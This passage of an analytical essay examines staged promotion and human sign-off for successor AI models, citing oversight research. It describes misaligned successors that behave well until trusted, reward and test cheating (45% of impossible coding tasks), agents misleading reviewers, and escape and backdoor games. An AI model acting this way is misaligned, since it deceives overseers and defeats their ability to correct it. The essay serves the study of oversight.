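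A misaligned successor also has a reason to behave well until the company trusts it. Suppose reviewers believe that 85% of successors are sound and never fail seriously. Another 10% are careless and fail seriously in one task in 500, and the remaining 5% are patient, meaning they will behave perfectly until they can influence a training run. A careless successor has only about a 0.25% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a serious failure, so a clean record makes carelessness very unlikely. But a patient successor produces the same record as a sound one, and after 3,000 clean tasks the chance that the successor is patient has risen slightly, from 5% to 5.6%.

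A patient successor takes a risk by waiting, since the company may replace it before it reaches the rung it wants. If later models will not share its aims, it might have to act early, when its access is still narrow. A long ladder therefore gives some protection, unless the successor can pass its aims on through training data it prepares on rung 3. To find a patient successor, reviewers would need evidence that does not depend on its conduct, such as training records or readings of its activations.

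Permissions are also easier to give than to take back. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at customer prices. Several teams had offered sessions where people helped researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell so far that one team stopped holding them. If OpenAI had to withdraw its agents, some of the human help they replaced would be gone.

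Duties can also grow without anyone deciding to extend them. Elon Musk said in March that at xAI "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" as each model builds the next, according to Mint. A company could counter this by making every permission expire after, say, 90 days unless a named person renews it, though people may start renewing permissions as automatically as they approve an agent's requests.

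OpenAI's withdrawal of its long-running model shows that a company can demote a model, at least after an incident. Its experience with Astra suggests that demotion may disrupt work less than managers fear. In August, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power its Astra-class models used in reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while other models' use rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. But moving work from a demoted model to another is safer only if the other model has qualified for the same stage.

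### How long one promotion takes

Suppose a company will promote a successor from rung 2 only when it is 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 0.1% of tasks. By the 3/*n* rule from behavioural testing, this takes about 3,000 tasks without a serious failure. If staff can check 50 tasks a day, the trial lasts 60 days, and a single failure makes it much longer.

| Serious failures in the trial | Tasks needed for the same confidence | Days at 50 a day |
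|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 60 |
| 1 | 4,750 | 95 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 126 |

The company has to choose a row before the trial starts. If it extends the trial each time the successor fails, an unacceptable successor gets several chances to pass, and the risk of promoting one rises above 5%.

Sound successors will sometimes fail the trial too. A successor that fails seriously in one task in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the standard allows, still has a 26% chance of at least one serious failure in 3,000 tasks. The standard is also not very strict. At 50 tasks a day, a 0.1% failure rate means a serious failure every 20 days on average. That may be tolerable in an isolated environment, but hardly in the training of the next model.

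More agents would not shorten the trial much, because people have to check the work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August, so it could generate 3,000 tasks in hours. But its monitoring passed only about 50 cases a week to people, who would need 60 weeks to check 3,000 tasks at that rate. Those 50 were suspicious cases chosen from a far larger number, though, and the company could assign more staff to a trial. If each task took an hour to check, about 38 people working full time could finish in ten days.

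Counting tasks becomes impractical from rung 3 upwards. If a project lasts two weeks and the company can supervise 50 at once, 3,000 projects would take more than two years. Reviewers would have to promote a successor to the upper rungs after closely examining a few dozen projects, and they could not be anywhere near 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

### When the next model arrives first

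The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If a new model arrived every 45 days, each would have a successor before it finished its first 60-day trial. If every promotion took 60 days, which is optimistic for the upper rungs, a model would need 240 days to move from the first rung to the fifth, and five newer models would have arrived by then.

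The company could let each model continue through the stages anyway. A proven model would then reach the top stage every 45 days, but it would always be about eight months old, so the effect would be close to the nine-month lag the AI Futures Project suggests. The company would also have about five models on trial at any time and roughly 250 tasks a day to check.

Managers would probably prefer to give a new model credit for its predecessor's record. If they counted each of the predecessor's 3,000 clean tasks as half a task, the new model would need only 1,500 of its own, which would take 30 days. This is reasonable if the new model is the old one with a little extra training and the company can show that its behaviour has barely changed. It is much harder to defend after a larger training run, as the incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview suggest.

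Faster research makes the problem worse because it brings the next model sooner without giving people more hours to check the last one. A company would have to decide in advance whether every new model must start at the first stage, even if its predecessor had reached a later one. If the company waits until a much more capable model is ready, the researchers who want to use that model will have a strong case for an exception.

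### What staged trust has achieved in medicine

Drug developers have long tested new drugs in stages. They usually start with a few dozen people, mainly to study safety and dose, then move to a few hundred patients, and then to hundreds or thousands in trials that compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. Many problems emerge only in the later stages. Thomas Hwang and colleagues (2016) followed 640 new drugs that had reached the last stage before approval and found that 54% failed, with safety problems accounting for 17% of the failures.

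A trial can also go wrong when it moves from one stage to the next. In a French trial in 2016, volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams of an experimental drug, and repeated daily doses of up to 20 milligrams, without serious harm. In the next group, which took 50 milligrams a day, one man died and several others fell ill. Similarly, a model might handle one difficult task and many easy ones, then fail on a long series of difficult ones.

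Passing every stage does not guarantee safety. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) examined 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them, or 32%, the agency later issued a serious new warning or safety notice, or the manufacturer withdrew the product. The median time to the first of these events was about four years, far longer than an AI model usually stays in service.

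Regulators also won't apply one drug's record to another that merely resembles it. The maker of a generic medicine can skip most trials only if it shows that its product has the same active ingredient and reaches the blood in the same way. AI companies have no comparable test of whether a successor is equivalent to its predecessor. Unlike a drug, a model might also behave well only until its trial is over.

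Medical training is a closer match in that respect. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, proposed in 2005 that supervisors decide separately for each activity how far to trust a trainee. Unlike Epoch AI's levels, the scale that developed from his proposal sets out what a trainee is permitted to do: first observe, then act with a supervisor in the room, then with one on call, then alone, and finally supervise others.

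It is less clear how well such grading protects patients. Kathleen Finn and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised trial at a Boston hospital in which senior doctors supervised trainees' ward rounds more closely than usual. Closely supervised teams made 91 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 108 under ordinary supervision, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Trainees spoke less and felt less independent under closer supervision, so it may have revealed less about their judgement.

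Bradley Gray and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 7,000 newly trained hospital doctors and found no clear connection between the ratings supervisors gave them at the end of training and whether their patients survived. Scores in an independent examination did predict survival. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores were about 8% less likely to die within a week of admission than patients of those in the bottom quarter. METR similarly doubted the reliability of Anthropic's survey of its own staff. A company that promotes successors in stages should therefore have examiners from outside the research team set and mark part of the test for each stage.

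## Does approval still mean anything when the successor outclasses its reviewers?

Approval is ceremonial if the reviewers would have made the same decision whatever the successor was like. More time or staff can often fix rubber-stamping, but they may not help when the successor is more capable than its reviewers. Reviewers could spend months reading every record and questioning every engineer, and still be as likely to approve an unacceptable model as an acceptable one. The company would then learn nothing about the model's safety from the approval.

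Conitzer describes how this could happen gradually. People keep the right to approve each step towards the next model, but they understand the steps less and less, and they let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge who has to decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges already tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, he thinks people would struggle to push back against a superhuman AI that vouches for an even more capable one. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes older automated systems in which a person is present only to check a box, because the designers never built the system to take that person's judgement into account.

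Researchers disagree about whether AI models must eventually exceed their reviewers' ability to judge them. Some say people cannot judge what they cannot follow. Others reply that checking work is easier than producing it, or that AI can help people check. There is a case for keeping human approval even if nobody can assess the models, because somebody still has to set the goals and pace and answer for the result.

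### Can people judge what they cannot follow?

Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before any of it becomes too difficult for an expert to understand. More reviewers could handle the volume, but not work that no expert could follow.

Conitzer imagines three levels that recursive self-improvement might reach. At the first, AI is far better at today's digital work, such as hacking systems and proving theorems. At the second, it also acts directly in the physical world, perhaps running factories of robots, but still reasons in terms that people understand. At the third, it thinks about the world in a way that people cannot grasp. Even if such an AI sincerely wanted people's opinion of its plans, they could not give a useful one. He compares this to asking a dog whether the household should move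 to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or the park first, but that doesn't help with the choice of country.

Conitzer questions the view that human intelligence is universal and can eventually understand anything, if slowly, and suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limit of what people can grasp intuitively. Predicting results may not be enough either, since an alien with a poor feel for mechanics might predict every experiment correctly and never think of the wheel. Similarly, a reviewer might predict a successor's test scores without imagining what it could do with its abilities.

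The gap in the dog analogy is enormous, while successive models are usually much closer in ability. A reviewer also only has to find out whether the successor deceives people or exceeds its permissions, not understand everything it can do. An employer can catch a brilliant accountant stealing without being able to do the accounts. But this kind of review works only if misconduct leaves traces that a less able person can recognize.

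### When is checking easier than producing?

Checking a completed sudoku is much quicker than solving one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) treats it as a fact that evaluation is easier than generation, and notes that many methods for supervising AI exploit this. How far this holds in research depends on the kind of output.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls a task "crisp" if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, and "fuzzy" if not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, which anyone can do even without being able to define a bus. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. The table applies the paper's distinction to research that one model might do for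 the next.

| Research output | How people could check it | Is checking easier? |
|---|---|---|
| A proof in a formal language | Run a proof-checking program | Yes, much easier |
| Code for an experiment | Run it, test it and read it | Usually, unless someone has hidden a flaw |
| A remedy for a fault that a benchmark measures | Score the model on tests the researcher never saw | Yes, for that fault |
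| A claim that results from small models apply to the successor | Expert judgement | Often not |
| A new measure of misalignment | Compare it with the model's real disposition, which nobody can observe directly | Often not |
| An overall estimate of the successor's risk | Weigh many related pieces of evidence | Often not |

A sign-off decision rests on the last row, where the conclusion can be badly wrong even if the evidence is sound. Suppose the older model has written ten papers, none containing a mistake, and each gives evidence that its successor is not scheming. The reviewers start with a 10% chance that the successor is scheming, and each result is twice as likely if it is not. If the papers are independent, together they divide the odds of scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves a chance of about 1 in 9,200. If all ten depend on the same assumption about how models behave, they may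 be worth no more than one paper, which leaves a chance of about 5%, nearly 500 times as high.

People can misjudge whole bodies of research. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible aether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory forced them to abandon the idea. Physics recovered because the error did little harm before later experiments exposed it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research has no equally safe way to learn from mistakes, because an overconfident assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned model before anyone noticed.

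Some researchers expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to spot than errors in human research, even if no model is sabotaging the work. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. AI models also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py and so reveal to the model being tested what the test is about. Today's errors are often easy to catch. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

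This is an argument rather than a measurement, and its strength depends on how much evidence a decision needs. If a single experiment could settle whether a successor was scheming, reviewers could concentrate on checking it, but no such experiment exists yet. For now, many parts of an approval are easier to check than to produce, but the judgement that combines them probably isn't.

### Early experiments with weak judges and weak supervisors

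Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is the best studied of these. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. If this works, each side exposes the other's false claims, and the judge needs to check only the points in dispute.

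Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person who has to accept or reject one model's answer is in much the same position as that judge. A reviewer who hears the case for a successor only from the model that helped build it is also in that position.

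Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate and consultancy on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and reading comprehension, with 128 questions per task. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued the cases, and models of equal or lower ability stood in for human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, but it helped little or not at all when both had the same information.

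In one of their results, approval was close to ceremonial. When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, the judge was equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. In the equivalent form of debate, the judge did slightly worse than with the consultant when the first debater was right, but much better when it was wrong. The opposing debater therefore gave the judge a reason to refuse, which the consultant alone had not done.

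Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, asked whether a weak supervisor could train a strong model to do better than the supervisor itself. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples with its own imperfect answers, and trained a larger model on those labels. They measured the result as

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is how well the larger model does when trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

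When GPT-4 was supervised by a model at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for confident predictions. But no method worked consistently across tasks, and results were particularly poor for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is perhaps the task closest to judging behaviour.

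The experiment was also easier than the real problem. GPT-4 had been trained on text by people far more capable than its supervisor, so it already had examples of better answers. A superhuman model may have no such examples, and it may be much better at imitating its supervisors' errors. The researchers could also tell how well the training had worked because they had the correct answers, which reviewers of a superhuman successor would not have.

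### What happens as the gap grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system pulls ahead. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini", and gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. The Guard's chance of winning is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)),

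where *E*_G and *E*_H are the two players' ratings. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent would win about 9% of games. Engels and colleagues also compared skill in each game with a general rating from a public chatbot ranking. This let them estimate the overseer's chances against a model 400 points stronger in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
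|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time in debate, so its much higher figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others. All four estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Adding steps helps when the game favours the overseer and hurts when it favours the other side.

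The games also differed in which side gained more from greater ability. In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no harder to judge. In the code game, the side hiding the flaw gained more, mainly because more capable models wrote more backdoors that worked. Those working backdoors were no harder to detect than the ones weaker models wrote.

These percentages come from lines fitted to the results of now-old models that were told to act maliciously. The tests used short programs and imaginary escapes, so the percentages are poor forecasts for a real gate. They are still good evidence that oversight does not automatically keep up with capability, and that the type of task matters as much as the size of the capability gap.

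### The newest debate results

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed the artificial requirement that one side defend an answer it would not choose. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score over consultancy. The score weights recognising right and wrong answers equally.

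| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Share each could solve alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |

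The two small changes could easily be due to chance. The gains were large even for Gemini 3 Flash, which could solve only one puzzle in eight alone. A judge can therefore usefully check work that it could rarely produce. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. At a sign-off gate, that would mean approving fewer unacceptable successors.

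The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings with no gain, the judge checked far less once it had a critique, and summarised the objection as if it were testimony. A company that gives its reviewers an AI critic should therefore track whether they check more or less than before. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so one independent critique may be enough. However, this evidence comes from only five pairings, and only from answers a computer could verify.

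In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to judge claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the safety of mirror life, that copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read one debate. Accuracy did not improve when judges had a single adviser instead, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

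That is a real correction of mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above guessing. Judging by the percentages, the group probably had 92 people, which would put the 95% confidence interval at about 47% to 68%. Groups that combined their answers by weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier in AI panels of similar judges, where minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. A review team might therefore benefit from recording each member's vote before discussion.

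AI judges improved much less consistently than human judges. GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. A company could not assume it would keep the benefit if it replaced its human judges with weaker models.

Weak judges may do better when AI advisers cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers resolved their disagreements step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but worsened those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison used one pair of advisers.

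None of these methods seems ready to be the basis for a sign-off decision. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier company using them in production. Bowkis and colleagues say that an overall estimate of risk requires recombining judgements that depend on each other, and that debate has no good way to do this. Debate might still help during training. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debate training reduced the exploitation of faulty rewards, but also another in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

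### Could AI researchers do the job better?

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported that AI agents had found remedies for ten common alignment failures, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to retrain a small open model, and shared their results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program scored the retrained models and disqualified any that had become significantly less capable.

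The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

If AI can repair such faults better than experienced people, it might also find them better, and a company might prefer its review to a person's. But Chen and colleagues do not treat the contest as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' best result came from about 150 scored attempts. The agents also started with a named fault and a way to measure it. They did not have to discover an unknown fault or decide whether a model was fit to take over research.

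A further experiment more closely resembled one model generation aligning the next. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early snapshot of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and raised the snapshot's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. Its best method needed only about 2,400 training examples. However, the two models scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the result is limited evidence about a successor that far outclasses the model aligning it. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

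The monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their methods, for instance by disguising a plan that broke the rules. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, reviewed the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, so it could have overlooked the same things in all three roles, and the 2.4% includes only the cheating it caught.

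Conitzer has a more basic objection to handing over alignment research completely. Creating the final automated researcher would be the last alignment work people did, and he doubts they could do it well without a clear idea of what might go wrong. The study supports using AI as an additional reviewer for known faults, but not as a replacement for a human decision, because people would still have to judge whether the list of faults was complete.

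### How risk accumulates over generations

In the earlier example, each approved successor had a 4.5% chance of being unacceptable. Over ten independent generations, the chance of at least one unacceptable successor is

1 − (1 − 0.045)¹⁰ ≈ 37%.

Engels and colleagues express the same idea as a half-life. If a failure has probability *p* at each review and reviews come at intervals of τ, the time until the chance of having avoided any failure drops to one half is

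*t*½ = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − *p*).

At 4.5%, this is about 15 generations. That would take seven and a half years with a new generation every six months, or less than two years with one every 45 days.

Real generations would not be independent, because an unacceptable model helps build the next one. This doesn't change the chance of a first unacceptable model, but it makes later ones more likely. If an unacceptable model were followed by another half the time, the chance that the tenth was unacceptable would be about 8% instead of 4.5%.

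Reviewers may also carry the same mistaken assumption from one generation to the next. In the extreme case, either all ten successors would be unacceptable, with a probability of 4.5%, or none would be. The chance of at least one unacceptable successor would then be 4.5%, far below the 37% for independent errors, but no later review would correct the first mistake.

The 37% is a reference point rather than a forecast, because the 4.5% is unlikely to stay constant. If the models became too capable for their reviewers to assess and approval became a formality, each approved successor would carry the full 10% risk that the example assumes before review, and the chance of at least one failure among ten successors would be 65%. But a company that discovered a failure in time could improve its tests and lower the risk for later generations.

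### What people could still decide

The half-life depends on both how often a company replaces its models and how well it reviews them. If the company waited twice as long between generations and the risk at each generation stayed the same, the half-life would double. People can decide to wait longer without understanding the next model, just as they can set the fixed lags and compute caps that some have proposed. This is the best reason to think approval would keep some purpose even if reviewers could no longer assess the successor.

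This view rests partly on Manheim and Homewood's distinction between control, which constrains a system before or during its operation, and oversight, which includes policy and governance. A board can oversee a company without doing its employees' work. Bowkis and colleagues expect that people might eventually steer automated research much as a funding body does, by evaluating results and allocating resources.

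Choosing goals seems to need less technical knowledge than judging methods. In the Anthropic study, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But people had decided which ten failures mattered and how to measure them. A board could similarly decide that a successor should work on medicine or security instead of building a more capable model.

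People's decisions about a successor's goals have effect only if the successor pursues those goals, which outclassed reviewers could not confirm. Steering is also difficult. Bowkis and colleagues count allocating resources between research directions among the fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight requires understanding a system well enough to detect when it fails.

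Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can effectively reduce a system's risks only if they have the power to change what happens, sufficient understanding, self-control and fitting intentions. These conditions could help determine what would be left of human approval when a successor outclasses its reviewers.

Reviewers can keep the power to act even when a successor is more capable than they are, since a company can still decline to run it. But if management ignores their refusals, or the successor can get around them, refusing is only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out, which requires attention and freedom from manipulation. A more capable successor could threaten reviewers' self-control by learning to exploit their biases. Whether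 reviewers have fitting intentions, here the wish to reduce the risk, depends more on their character and incentives than on the model's ability.

Sterz and colleagues hold that power, understanding and self-control together make a person morally responsible. Of these, understanding is the most at risk. A person who signs without understanding the successor might therefore be responsible for the decision to go ahead blindly, but not fully responsible for everything the successor then does. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a drone experiment in which people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash.

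Sterz and colleagues require only that a person know there is a risk and what would reduce it. An outclassed reviewer may know that she cannot tell whether a successor is safe, and that refusing it would keep it out of the next model's training, so she can refuse it. If she is consistent, she will refuse every successor she cannot assess, including the sound ones. People will then learn as little about the models from her refusals as they would from approvals given as a formality. But the refusals would still slow the sequence down, and they would give a company that wants its newest model approved a reason to pay for better ways of judging it.
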